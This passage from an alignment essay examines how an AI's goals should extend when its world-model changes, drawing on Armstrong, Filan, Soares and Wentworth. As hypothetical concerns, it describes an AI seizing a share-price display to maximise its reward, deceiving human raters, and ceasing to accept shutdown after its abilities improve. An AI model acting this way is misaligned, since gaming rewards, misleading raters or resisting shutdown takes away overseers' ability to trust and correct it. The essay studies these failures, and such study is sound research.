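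Asking shops would not help if the designer had written the goal as "keep the balance high". "Count all funds" and "count the funds that shops accept" gave the same balance in every case before the new account existed, but now they lead to different decisions about whether to move the money. In Armstrong's terms, they are two natural refactorings, and the goal has splintered. The discovery about money makes this goal ambiguous, though it leaves a goal about security intact.

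A concept dropped from the goal stays in the predictive model. An AI that ignored the difference between the two kinds of funds would move the money, and the man would probably be unable to pay his rent. Even the blockchain could matter if a contract released the man's savings when the chain reached a certain length. The AI would then have to track the length to know when he could pay, but it would not have to decide whether a longer chain was good.

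### When a means cannot be dropped

The reconstruction depends on v keeping its meaning when z changes, but "security" may not. Suppose a new kind of money lets the man pay every bill, but the company that issues it can cancel it at any time. People might disagree about whether he is secure, and better predictions about the company would not resolve the disagreement. The concept of security would need extending even though the discovery was about money.

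The AI also needs a way to recognise v among its new features. If it learned "secure" only from records in which every secure person had a high balance, it may have no concept of security apart from the balance. The balance would then be only a test for security, as a stopped heart once was for death. When such a test fails, somebody has to work out what it was a test for before the AI can treat its result as an ordinary fact about the world.

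Some concepts are valued both as ends and as means. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* gives the example of someone who wants to own a dog for its own sake and also for companionship. An AI that found this person some other companion would supply only part of what they wanted. Such a concept has to go in v, though finding out which concepts people value intrinsically is a separate problem.

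Working out every consequence of every action takes too long, so planners also use a shortcut, which is to store a value for the means. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone who wants chocolate plans to drive to the supermarket, and so aims to get into the car. This works because getting into the car usually leads to the supermarket, but it fails if the only way in is to rip the door off with a steam shovel. Yudkowsky therefore says that a planner sometimes has to discard the stored value and calculate expected utility directly.

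An AI that had stored "a high balance is good" and never recalculated that value would move the man's money just as readily as one whose goal was the balance. So leaving a concept out of the reward function is not enough. The system also has to go back to what people value when the means no longer leads to its usual end.

### What Filan's objection is about

Filan doubted that the question about his bank balance was entirely empirical, partly because an AI could not give him fully detailed examples of a world with a longer blockchain and ask what he wanted there. Producing one would require solving difficult computational problems. Armstrong replied that Filan had just described such a world in words, and that Armstrong had understood him. He thought any chaotic process could replace the blockchain in the example, and that the AI could treat such processes as noise because there is little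 evidence that human preferences depend on them.

Filan's other reason is harder to answer. He said that the AI does not know how the values behind his bank balance would change with a longer chain. If we replace the balance with security, there are still two extensions. Under one, security is good at any length. Under the other, security is good until the chain reaches some length N, and bad from then on. Written as a utility function, the second is

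u_N(v, z) = u(v) while the chain is shorter than N, and −u(v) afterwards.

As long as N lies in the future, u and u_N give the same score to every situation anyone has met. Both satisfy the refactoring equation. The reconstruction began with a utility that depends only on v, which assumes that the length of the chain doesn't matter. "Keep wanting security, whatever the length of the blockchain" is also an extension, though one so obvious that people hardly notice choosing it.

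Filan thought there was one correct extension, under which he does not care about the length of the blockchain and still wants his balance to go up. He asked how a programmer would make the AI choose that extension.

### Green and grue

Armstrong compared such reversals to the "grue and bleen" examples that philosophers use to discuss induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, Goodman defined something as grue if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. All emeralds examined so far are green, so they are also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two hypotheses make different predictions about the first emerald examined after t.

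"Security is good" corresponds to green, and "security is good until the chain reaches length N, then bad" corresponds to grue. More observations from before the chain reaches N will not distinguish between them, just as more green emeralds observed before t do not count against grue.

Goodman argued that we can't reject grue just because its definition mentions a time. He used a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that speaker the definition of green would be the one that mentions a time. According to the encyclopedia, the two languages are symmetrical in all their semantic and syntactic properties, so no rule about the form of a definition can exclude grue.

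Excluding every concept that refers to a time would also exclude some good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which cosmologists can use in good hypotheses. People's goals can also depend on time. A couple saving for a house want a high bank balance until they buy the house, and are content for the balance to fall when they do. An AI that rejected every goal that changes at some point in time would misunderstand the couple.

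Goodman's own solution was to look at which words people have used in their predictions. They have used "green" much more often than "grue", so "green" is better *entrenched*, and when the evidence is equal, he prefers the hypothesis with the better-entrenched word. The encyclopedia describes this as an account of how people choose their concepts, which does not ultimately justify the choice. This weakness matters less for learning what people value than for predicting the colour of the next emerald. Emeralds do not depend on human habits, but the way people extend their concepts is part of what the AI is trying to learn.

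### Evidence and simplicity

Armstrong first replied that a real reversal should leave some evidence. If Filan wanted his balance to fall after a certain date, he might have said that he planned to cash out then, or that he thought Bitcoin was evil. Without such a hint or any relevant change, Armstrong would ignore the possibility, as people do in empirical questions.

A person's silence is a good reason to dismiss a reversal that they would know about. Suppose the AI starts by giving a reversal a 50% probability, and a person who intended one would have mentioned it nine times out of ten. If the person has said nothing, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%. But if the person does not foresee the reversal, they would have said nothing in either case, so their silence is not evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

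Whether a preference for simple rules favours the steady goal depends on the features the AI uses, as in Armstrong's example of the standard temperature. If a feature measures security directly, the reversing goal takes longer to state because it has a turning point. Armstrong mentioned this extra length but said he was not relying on it. Suppose instead that the model has a feature s∗ that measures security before the chain reaches length N and its negative afterwards. The reversing goal is then "increase s∗", and the steady goal needs a turning point.

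The penalty for adding a reversal to the rule may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose a rule loses half its weight for each extra yes-or-no choice needed to specify it. Suppose also that the clause "reverse when the chain reaches length…" takes ten choices, and picking one of about a million lengths takes another twenty. A reversal at one particular length then has about a billionth of the weight of the steady rule, but the million or so possible reversals together have about a thousandth. The AI could therefore be almost certain that nothing will reverse at the next block and still be less certain about the distant future. The thousandth comes entirely from the ten choices, and that number would be different if the rules were written in another language.

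### How other human values behave

Armstrong relied more on what human values are generally like. No part of human values seems to turn into its opposite for no reason, so it would be surprising if one did. He could imagine a world where preferences often worked that way, but he did not think we live in it.

Parfit invented several people whose concerns change at an arbitrary line. One has "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". He cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Another cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now. A third is generous to flood victims who live less than a mile away but will not help people a quarter of a mile further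 off.

Parfit considers these patterns irrational, because the date of a pain or the location of a victim does not justify such a difference in concern. He also says that the patterns are imaginary, which supports Armstrong. But he describes them as cruder versions of common patterns. Many people care less about pains that are further in the future, and more about members of their own community. Armstrong can therefore say that human concern rarely changes sharply at an arbitrary line, but not that time and distance have no effect on it. An AI that assumed they had no effect would misjudge what many people care about.

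Some apparent jumps have a good explanation. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays is not obviously irrational. Street imagines that he becomes detached from pain on Tuesdays, much as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals, and so hardly suffers. The post objects that Tuesdays then feel different from other days, so he may care about this difference and not about the date.

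It proposes a test in which the man chooses between intense suffering on a Tuesday, caused by a machine that can also make him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he cares about suffering, he will choose Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, he cares about the date itself.

This test shows where a feature belongs in the reconstruction. If the man cares about suffering, the day of the week affects how likely pain is to make him suffer, so it belongs in P(v | z, a). If he cares about the day itself, it belongs in the utility function u. A designer could apply a similar test to the blockchain by asking people to compare two situations that differ only in the length of the chain. If they have no preference, that is a reason to leave the length out of u.

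The evidence from other values has the same limit as the evidence about emeralds, because all of it comes from before N. It shows that many earlier lengths have passed without a reversal. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate of the chance of something that has not happened yet, the chance of a reversal at the next step is 1/(n + 2) after n steps without one. After 1,000 steps, that is about one in a thousand. But the rule assumes that the next step is like the earlier ones, and someone who defends u_N would deny that the step to N is like them.

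### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they value, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. He expects that people would tend to say no if asked whether they would like their values to reverse once the blockchain gets longer, and he would count that answer as evidence against extending their values in that way. Parfit similarly allows that a theory of rational choice may give no weight to desires that people wish they did not have.

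Armstrong added that observations alone cannot establish what people value. The AI also needs assumptions about how people's statements relate to their values, which let it use their answers as evidence of those values.

The answers, however, also come from before the chain reaches length N. They fit the hypothesis that people don't want their values to reverse, but they also fit the hypothesis that people don't want this until then and welcome it afterwards. Meta-preferences can therefore rule out a reversal only if the AI already extends them in the ordinary way. Asking about preferences at a higher level would raise the same problem. The same method could cast doubt on any prediction, so the problem is not specific to meta-preferences, but it does mean that they cannot be the only thing that excludes reversals.

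Designers could also exclude reversals by hand. Armstrong compares this with a filter for clickbait, headlines that attract people's attention when it isn't good for them. A programmer who tells the filter that lists are likely to be clickbait has made a value judgment, perhaps without realising it. A rule against assuming that values reverse for no reason would also be a value judgment, and Armstrong sees nothing wrong with that if tests show that the rule works. He imagines scoring each candidate extension on its simplicity, whether it reverses at random and how well it fits people's meta-preferences, then choosing the one with the best total.

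The difficulty is defining "for no reason". One more block is no reason to stop wanting a patient's heart to keep beating, but the permanent loss of the patient's consciousness may be. To write a rule that tells these cases apart, a programmer must say which changes matter to people, and Filan had asked how the AI would know that. When Filan pressed Armstrong on what "not randomly reversing" meant in terms a programmer could use, Armstrong suggested averaging.

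### Averaging opposed extensions

Armstrong suggested that the odd extensions would mostly cancel out. For every extension under which people suddenly want the opposite, there is another under which they want the same thing twice as strongly, and there is no particular reason to prefer either. As a comparison, he waved his arm while holding a mug and said that the movement might cause a tsunami three years later, or prevent one. People ignore such possibilities because they have no reason to expect one more than the other.

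Filan answered with an example about human happiness. Suppose that people value it today at X. One extension values it tomorrow at +X, and another at −X. The average is

(X + (−X)) / 2 = 0,

so an AI that averaged the two would stop valuing happiness altogether.

Armstrong replied that this is the wrong pair to average if people have valued human life at roughly the same level, X, for many days. In that case, he argued, it would be equally odd for them to suddenly stop valuing it or to suddenly value it twice as much. Averaging 0 and 2X gives X, the result he wanted, but other pairs give other answers.

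| Two extensions with equal weight | Average |
|---|---|
| Same as before (X) and reversed (−X) | 0 |
| Reversed (−X) and doubled (2X) | X/2 |
| Worthless (0) and doubled (2X) | X |
| Worthless (0) and reversed at double strength (−2X) | −X |

Armstrong's pair gives X because 0 and 2X are equally far from X. Someone who began with the reversal could instead choose 0 and −2X, which are equally far from −X, and get −X. The cancelling therefore works only if one has already decided that "the same as before" is the right centre.

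Unequal weights solve this problem, if there is a reason for them. If the AI gives the reversal probability p and the steady extension probability 1 − p, the average is

(1 − p)X − pX = (1 − 2p)X.

Filan's example has p = 1/2, so the result is 0. With p = 0.01, the result is 0.98X, and the AI would value happiness almost as much as before. Averaging gives the right sign whenever the AI considers the steady extension more likely than the reversal, but it does not determine p.

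A cautious compromise between the two extensions does no better. Armstrong pointed out that a goal of making paperclips combines easily with a goal of human flourishing, because the world can have more of both. When two goals are exactly opposite, any outcome that is better for one is worse for the other. He agreed that cautious combinations do not really work in such cases, and called them a placeholder for a fuller method.

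Armstrong thought the remaining difficulty was exactly like the problem of induction. Filan said that one can deal with induction by having a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence, and suggested that the AI needs a prior over possible concepts. Armstrong agreed and said he would look for one in complexity, in how other human values behave and in people's meta-preferences. He had offered the same considerations against reversals. Each gives an AI some reason to make p small, but only if the AI already expects human values after N to resemble those before it.

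### What remains of the argument

Filan's objection shows that "mostly an empirical question" leaves out an assumption. An AI can learn from facts about banks and blockchains how to keep a man secure, but not that security will still be good when the chain of means leading to it is longer. Filan stated the missing assumption in a form that a designer could adopt as a default: when a new feature appears, the AI keeps valuing the same features in the same way unless something indicates that it shouldn't.

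With that default, the restriction still saves a great deal of work. The AI that looks after the man's savings can change its model of money any number of times, and people only have to decide what "security" means. Extending every concept would still require a prior, because "balance" and "blockchain" also have grue-like extensions.

But the default applies to every feature outside v, including features nobody has discovered yet. This is harmless if the AI learns only that there is one more block. But if it learned that a new treatment kept people healthy but ended their consciousness, and nobody had included consciousness in v, it would by default go on valuing their health as before.

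## How extending a value differs from extending a scientific concept

An AI has to revise its concepts to make good predictions, whether or not anyone asks it to. For example, an AI that learned physics from textbooks that predate relativity will have to change what it means by "mass", because its old concept will lead to failed predictions. The main argument that designers need to do something special for values is that failed predictions don't expose a bad concept of human flourishing, so the AI may not correct that concept on its own.

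### What corrects a mistaken concept

Suppose an AI uses Newton's formula for momentum, mass times velocity, for a particle travelling at 60% of the speed of light. Under relativity the momentum is 1.25 times as large, so every measurement will disagree with the AI's prediction. Ordinary training, which adjusts a system to reduce its errors, will then push the AI towards the relativistic concept.

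Now suppose that the AI's goal is to promote flourishing, and that it learned from surveys to equate flourishing with people saying they are satisfied with their lives. A new drug makes people say this even as they lose interest in their friends and work. The AI may predict all of the drug's effects correctly, including this loss of interest, so that its world-model contains no error. The fault is in its goal, which includes the survey answers but not people's interest in their friends and work. Measuring the drug's effects can't contradict the goal, because the goal is not a prediction about those effects.

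Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, argues that when a system has a false belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Questions about the environment have roughly one set of right answers, and training pushes systems towards it. But there are many possible utility functions that an agent could hold consistently, and if one of them fits every test case but goes wrong elsewhere, the tests won't correct it.

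Armstrong noticed a related problem in AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of its observations. If the evidence began to favour quantum mechanics, AIXI would shift its confidence from programs that simulate classical physics to ones that simulate quantum physics, and would go on predicting well. But AIXI adjusts its confidence after every observation, and nothing in its algorithm would signal that somebody should check the goal after this particular adjustment.

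People can help supply the missing correction by telling the AI that the drugged patients are not flourishing, but human judgment is less reliable than a particle detector. MIRI points out that people who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings learns the errors too. An AI can also earn good ratings by deceiving the raters. And people can correct the AI only if they have a view about the case. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. More feedback can supply the first kind, but somebody has to find a way to settle the second.

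*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, suggests that the contrast with science is too sharp. Human mathematicians built modern mathematics without the software that can now check formal proofs. They relied on discernment, the review's term for a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which improves with practice even without external feedback. People use the same sense in moral philosophy. An AI that had it might notice that "drugged, friendless people are flourishing" conflicts with nearly everything else people say about a good life.

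That would be a real correction, and it weakens the claim that nothing can improve a concept of flourishing. However, several views of flourishing may each be coherent, including the view that only satisfaction matters. A mathematician's hunch may also later be proved or refuted by a counterexample, whereas for values the standard of success is part of what needs extending, as Armstrong observed on AXRP. People want their concepts to extend well, but they use their values to judge what counts as "well", and that judgment also has to be carried into the new situation.

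### Why capabilities might outrun goals

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares bases a prediction on this asymmetry. He expects that an AI system will at some point start to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour will not extend with its abilities. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

His explanation is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every fact about combining bags of apples. He pictures accurate thinking as a well that systems slide into as they improve. A system's goals are a free parameter, and no similar well draws them towards what people want.

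Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, and it produced humans who wanted food and sex. Once humans could reason about genes, they could have started eating and having sex purely to spread them, but they invented condoms instead. Their ability to understand the world had extended to rockets and genetics, but their motives had never matched what selection favoured.

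Evolution is a single example, and AI training differs from it in several ways. One commenter on the post noted that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between the two, so the analogy alone can't show which proposals will fail. Another commenter pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas designers can train a world-model and a reward function separately and have the AI use both to work out its plans. The AI can then use the world-model to test a plan in any scenario, without waiting for training data. The commenter thought this made the problem easier but left it far from solved, because the true reward function is complex and the data about it may contain systematic errors.

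Armstrong accepts most of the asymmetry. On AXRP he described a gain in capability as a change in the AI's world-model, presumably an improvement. He expects things to go "hideously wrong" if the model improves while the goals keep their original naive definitions, but if the goals change along with the model, part of the alignment problem is solved. For him, treating values separately means working to make the goals change in this way.

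### One successor, two or none

Relativity left energy and inertial mass with roughly one successor each, while "temperature" has two and the Greek element "air" has none.

Armstrong warned on AXRP that physics may give a misleading impression of how often a concept has a single successor. Physicists may have considered several continuations and discarded all but one, so the one they kept now looks inevitable. Physics also has an advantage that may not carry over to values. Extending a concept is easy when the later concept describes something basic and the earlier one approximated it. At everyday speeds, relativistic momentum is almost exactly mass times velocity, so Newton's concept was already a close approximation of the newer one. Armstrong doesn't think that human preferences approximate a simple formula in this way. They are pieces of value that people formed in many different situations,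 and they often contradict each other when someone tries to write them down.

A scientist can easily keep two successors to one concept. A model of a hospital ward can include both the thermometer reading and how warm each patient feels, and predict both. But if the ward's AI has the goal "keep patients at a good temperature", and a feverish patient is shivering in a room at 22 degrees, the right heating setting depends on which successor the AI uses. It can learn what each setting would do to the patient from better physics and neuroscience, but not which successor the goal was about.

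A concept with no successor creates a different difficulty. Filan objected on AXRP that he still talks about air, and that people mostly agree about which things around them are air. Armstrong asked whether that would hold on another planet, and what had become of "earth". Both have a point, because people can still identify air in everyday life even though the theory of the classical elements was abandoned. "Keep the air in this room fresh" is therefore still a usable goal. But a physician whose goal was to balance the air and fire in a patient's body would have to go back to the purpose of that balance, such as the patient's health.

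### Honour, gender and happiness

For moral examples, Armstrong imagines three programmers in different centuries. Homer programs an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer, programs a Victorian AI to protect women. A modern programmer tells a superintelligent AI to increase human happiness. Armstrong holds that honour has already splintered, gender is splintering now, and happiness probably will.

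"Honour" has referred to reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity and the right to go first, among other things. Armstrong suspects that most people in an honour culture would still have felt strongly that it was one well-defined thing. These meanings would conflict for Homer's AI if it ran today. For example, a merchant who admits to a mistake nobody had noticed shows integrity but damages his reputation.

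Armstrong's point about gender is that people could once infer much more from a single fact. In middle-class Victorian England, anyone who knew that a person wore dresses in public could infer that she almost certainly could not vote, could not own property if she was married, and was expected to run the household. By the 1960s, people in Britain could still roughly define two genders, but they could infer much less from the definition. Babbage might have used "protect women" to mean both keeping them safe and keeping them dependent on their husbands, without ever having had to separate the two.

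Happy people today tend to have friends, good health and some freedom of action. They also have carbon-based bodies, a certain mix of hormones, a sense of identity and experiences that continue from one day to the next. Armstrong is confident that happiness doesn't require carbon, but he thinks there is no answer yet to whether someone with no continuity of experience would be happy. People formed the concept of happiness in a world where all these features went together, and they will choose whether it requires continuity.

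Armstrong also thinks that some choices would be plainly worse than others. Statues of happy people and written stories about them should not count as happy. The two claims are compatible if happiness is seen as a cluster of features. A statue has a smile and almost none of the other features, while the person without continuity may lack only one or two, so people can reject the statue without deciding about the person. Armstrong made a similar point on AXRP about how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth. He said the exchange rate is undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out, but most of the answers people might give would avoid both a world without art and a world without people.

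Armstrong asks how Homer could best have extended his own concepts. Telling him to use modern ones would not help, because those will splinter too. Armstrong's favourite example of success, also from AXRP, is the claim that "all men are created equal". Its writers did not intend votes for women, but he sees a relatively direct path from their words to the suffragettes. He says legal equality is itself a distillation of many inconsistent feelings about fairness. If people started again from those feelings, they might arrive at something quite different.

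Armstrong thinks that human rights, such as legal equality, have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is relatively clear. Some of the fiercest disputes about these rights concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is unclear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers and had some values that humans lack, human rights would be much harder to apply. An AI that could create new kinds of minds could quickly produce many unclear cases like these.

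### Whether people kept their true values

Armstrong doubts that humans reliably kept their values through past changes of world-model. If they had, designers could study how they did it and copy the method. In an exchange of comments, he gives the example of contraception. Before it was available, he says, people seemed to value having children and enjoying sex as a bundle. Contraception separated the two, and many people continued to enjoy sex without having children.

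Armstrong compares them to an AI that runs a company, takes its reward from a display of the share price and eventually seizes the display. As with the falsified carbon dioxide readings, the number and the thing it measured had always moved together. Armstrong regards seizing the display as a perfectly correct extension of the AI's reward. Most people now regard contraception as consistent with what humans really valued, but he expects that people surveyed before its invention would have given very mixed answers. He suspects that people look at whichever part of the bundle survived and then call it their true values.

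The other commenter disagreed about the mechanism, arguing that people's desires come from many kinds of past reinforcement and that using contraception is nothing like seizing a reward signal. The commenter wanted researchers to study the learning process that makes people good at handling such changes. Armstrong was more interested in the procedure people follow. He thought it might work beyond the situations in which it arose, just as addition works for numbers too large to grasp at a glance. He granted that people have "a certain skill" at adjusting their values, along with many failings, but doubted that the purely human version would work all the way up to superintelligence.

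Armstrong's doubt affects how anyone could test a system that extends values. A physicist can check a new concept of mass against measurements that do not depend on the physicist's opinion. If an AI extends "happiness" over several decades, people will judge the result by the values they hold by then, which the AI may have helped to form.

### Concepts that different minds might share

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a more hopeful view, the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which many kinds of minds that learn about the same world will form roughly the same concepts, because the structure of the world makes some summaries much more useful than others. If the concepts behind human values are among them, a capable AI will acquire them while learning to predict. Designers would then only have to point the AI's goal at the right concepts, without having to build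 or extend them.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when such concepts can be translated. A latent variable, such as the bias of a die, is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. The result concerns when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

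Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' variables fully explain how X₁ and X₂ are related. They call this condition *mediation*. For a latent variable Λ, it means that once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Alice's variable also has to satisfy *redundancy*, which means that each observation is enough on its own to determine it:

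Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no further information about a distant chunk.

Suppose a factory dyes objects in batches, each either red or blue, and packs two objects from the same batch in each box. Each object may also have a scratch, independently of everything else. Alice explains what she sees in a box by the colour of the batch. Either object reveals the colour, and given the colour the scratches are unrelated, so her variable is a natural latent. Bob thinks in terms of four dye vats, of which vats 1 and 2 are red and vats 3 and 4 are blue, so the vat number determines Alice's colour.

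If Alice had used a more detailed variable, "the colour of the batch, and whether the first object has a scratch", it would still satisfy mediation. It would fail redundancy, because you can't tell from the second object whether the first has a scratch. The translation would also fail, because Bob's vat number contains no information about scratches.

The general proof works the same way. A variable that satisfies mediation must carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. A variable that can be recovered from either observation alone is shared information, so every mediating variable determines it. To show that redundancy is also necessary, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

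The result also holds approximately. In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, compared with 1 bit for a single fair coin flip. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

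### Whether value concepts qualify

The theorem applies to any latent variables that meet its conditions. Wentworth and Lorell do not claim that concepts such as happiness meet them, and they note that a natural latent does not always exist. They expect on intuitive grounds that different minds will tend to form natural latents. They reason that a system with limited capacity should tend to store the smallest variable that links its observations, and that a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track what many inputs reveal.

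Some evidence suggests that minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down most of the possible meanings. Researchers have found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and networks trained by different teams seem to develop similar internal representations. In its 2022 list, MIRI expected that an AI would not think in the concepts people use. The findings about neural networks count against the strongest form of that claim, but they do not show that networks share the concepts people care about most.

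Armstrong describes Victorian gender in terms close to redundancy, since one visible fact revealed most of the others. That redundancy declined when the concept splintered. The same thing happens with the red cubes and blue eggs in his formalism. While every object is one or the other, whether it is a red cube or a blue egg is an exact natural latent between colour and shape. If Alice uses "rube" for red things and Bob uses it for cubes, they can still translate perfectly.

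Now suppose that half of all objects are still red and half are still cubes, but colour and shape disagree in one object out of ten. Someone who knows an object's shape then has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its colour. If colour and shape disagree half the time, the uncertainty is a full bit, and Alice learns nothing from Bob's word.

The theorem is still true in the new world, but its conditions are no longer met. A scientist who expects a better theory of the same observations can therefore take reassurance from it, as when a physicist who studies gases learns about atoms. It gives no such assurance when the AI, or anything else, changes which features occur together, which is what worries Armstrong about happiness.

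A defender of natural abstractions could answer that happiness may be a natural latent over some other pair of observations. Even if smiles and hormone levels stopped varying together, a person's brain activity at two different moments might still reveal a common state. Brain research could find such a state, which would be an important discovery, but there could be more than one. Physical temperature is a natural latent across the chunks of a gas, and the feeling of warmth might be one across a person's reports and reactions. Similarly, if "happiness" divides into a passing feeling and a lasting satisfaction with life, both could be equally natural. The hypothesis would then help designers narrow the options to a few good candidates, but they would still have to choose among them.

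Armstrong shares part of the hope. On the AXRP podcast, he imagined an AI that has learned from videos of happy people. The theory that best fits its reward is that it should produce more such videos. But he expects an AI with a good world-model to see the alternative theory that the reward is about real people being happy. He thinks it would find this far more easily than a theory about share prices or the moons of Jupiter, which he called a strong belief that he had not proved.

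### Having the concept and pursuing it

A system can have the right concept and still not act on it, which is the part of the problem that concerns Soares most. He wrote that nearly all the research proposals of the time assumed the sharp left turn away or addressed something else, and in a later post he went through them to explain why he thought the problem was neglected.

He illustrates the danger with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games and other simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals that its operators describe in English, to let them remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. When its abilities suddenly improve, its thinking stays accurate but it no longer accepts shutdown. The same worry applies to Armstrong's programme, because the AI would also have learned in training to extend goals sensibly, and that habit may fail at the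 same moment. The AI might know exactly how people would extend "flourishing" and still not pursue it, just as people understand genetic fitness without pursuing it.

Soares also thinks aiming a powerful AI at anything in particular is harder than deciding where to aim it. He thinks working out what humanity values would be far too difficult for the first such system, and he would give it a simple, limited goal instead.

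Armstrong's remarks on AXRP answer some of this. He plans to give an AI, from the beginning, a process for extending its values as its world changes, rather than a goal that is replaced whenever people change their minds. In retrospect, each extension would look like something the AI had learned about a goal it already had. The AI would also need only one of many acceptable extensions, which is less than Soares's objection about difficulty assumes. Armstrong does not show that training would produce an AI that follows such a process once it is much more capable. He calls the difficulty of this "far more an experimental question" than a theoretical one.

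A language model's good answers to moral questions are evidence that it has learned moral concepts, but much weaker evidence that it pursues the values they describe. Soares anticipated such results in 2022 and said they would not reassure him. He wrote that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this does not make chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence more likely to give up their hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. The same results give more support to Wentworth's hypothesis, which predicts that a system trained to predict human text will acquire many human concepts.

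What the results show, even about concepts, depends on which questions the models answer. Ordinary questions about happiness can't separate the candidates, just as ordinary rubes and bleggs couldn't. Researchers would have to ask both people and models about cases such as a cheerful person with no memory of yesterday. If nearly everyone agrees, as they presumably would about the statue, a model that disagrees has extended the concept badly. But a model that sides with the majority when people are divided may have learned only which answer is more common.

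## How to find the concepts that values depend on

Armstrong's restriction saves work only if someone can tell which concepts people value for their own sake. The reward function is an imperfect guide because it may include things people value only as means and omit things they value a great deal. One kind of omission is hard to avoid when a system learns its reward from examples.

### Features that never vary in training

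Suppose designers train an AI on records of happy and sad people, and reward it for making more people happy. Everyone in the records is human, so the AI can tell the happy people from the sad ones without checking that they are human, and the learned reward need not include that condition. In his 2020 proposal, Armstrong warned that, for this reason, such an AI might replace people with humanoid robots.

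Let "cheerful" and "human" each equal 1 when someone has the property and 0 otherwise. For any number c, the reward

cheerful + c·(human − 1)

gives every happy person in the records 1 and every sad person 0, because human − 1 is 0 for all of them. A cheerful robot scores 1 − c. If c is 0, the robot is worth as much as a happy person, and if c is 5, it scores −4. The simplest choice is c = 0. Rubes and bleggs at least differed in shape as well as colour, so shape was a visible candidate for what the reward counted. Nothing in the happiness records suggests that being human is a candidate at all.

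Armstrong's remedy is to reward the AI for keeping the world's features as they usually were in training. If Q(e) is the probability of an environment e under the model learned in training, the extra reward is log Q(e). This is 0 when e is certain and becomes more negative as e becomes less likely. Armstrong suggests grouping similar environments together, and perhaps setting a lower limit, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

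He combines this with the learned reward R as a product:

(max R − R) · log Q(e),

where max R is the highest value that R took in training. The product doesn't do what he wants. The first factor is 0 when R reaches its maximum, so the whole product is then 0, however strange the world has become. And since log Q is never positive, 0 is the best score that any environment with R up to max R can get. Suppose max R is 10:

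| World | R | Q | log Q | Product | R + log Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly happy humans | 9 | 0.01 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 4.4 |
| Cheerful robots | 10 | 10⁻¹² | −27.6 | 0 | −17.6 |

The product ranks the robots higher. Adding log Q to R instead gives the ranking people would want. Armstrong mentions an additive version, with a constant α to set the size of the penalty, but the printed formula adds the same product, which is still zero at the maximum. The formula should be R + α log Q.

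The designer has to choose α. In this example the humans win only if α is above about 0.043. If a new vaccine would raise R from 9 to 9.5, in a world with a Q of 0.0001, the AI will accept it only if α is below about 0.109. An α between these two values works in both cases because the robots are so much less likely than the vaccine. But log Q measures only how unusual a world is, so a cure and a catastrophe that were equally unusual would get the same penalty.

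Armstrong thought that the penalty was almost certainly too restrictive. For example, if the date is one of the features, every moment after training counts as abnormal. He proposed two ways to loosen the penalty. Designers can add more examples, such as robots labelled as bad outcomes, so that the difference shows up in R itself. They can also let chosen features vary freely, or let two features that always occurred together vary independently. For a medical AI trained on healthy people, they might separate working digestion from brain activity and tell the AI to protect brain activity.

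Armstrong describes an automatic car that learns to take passengers to the airport by copying good journeys. In all of them, the passengers survived, their luggage arrived intact and the car was yellow. The data contain no reason to care more about survival than about yellow paint, and the AI may not even have a feature that corresponds to survival. A designer therefore has to decide that the car's colour can change but the passengers must survive, which requires already knowing which of the two people value.

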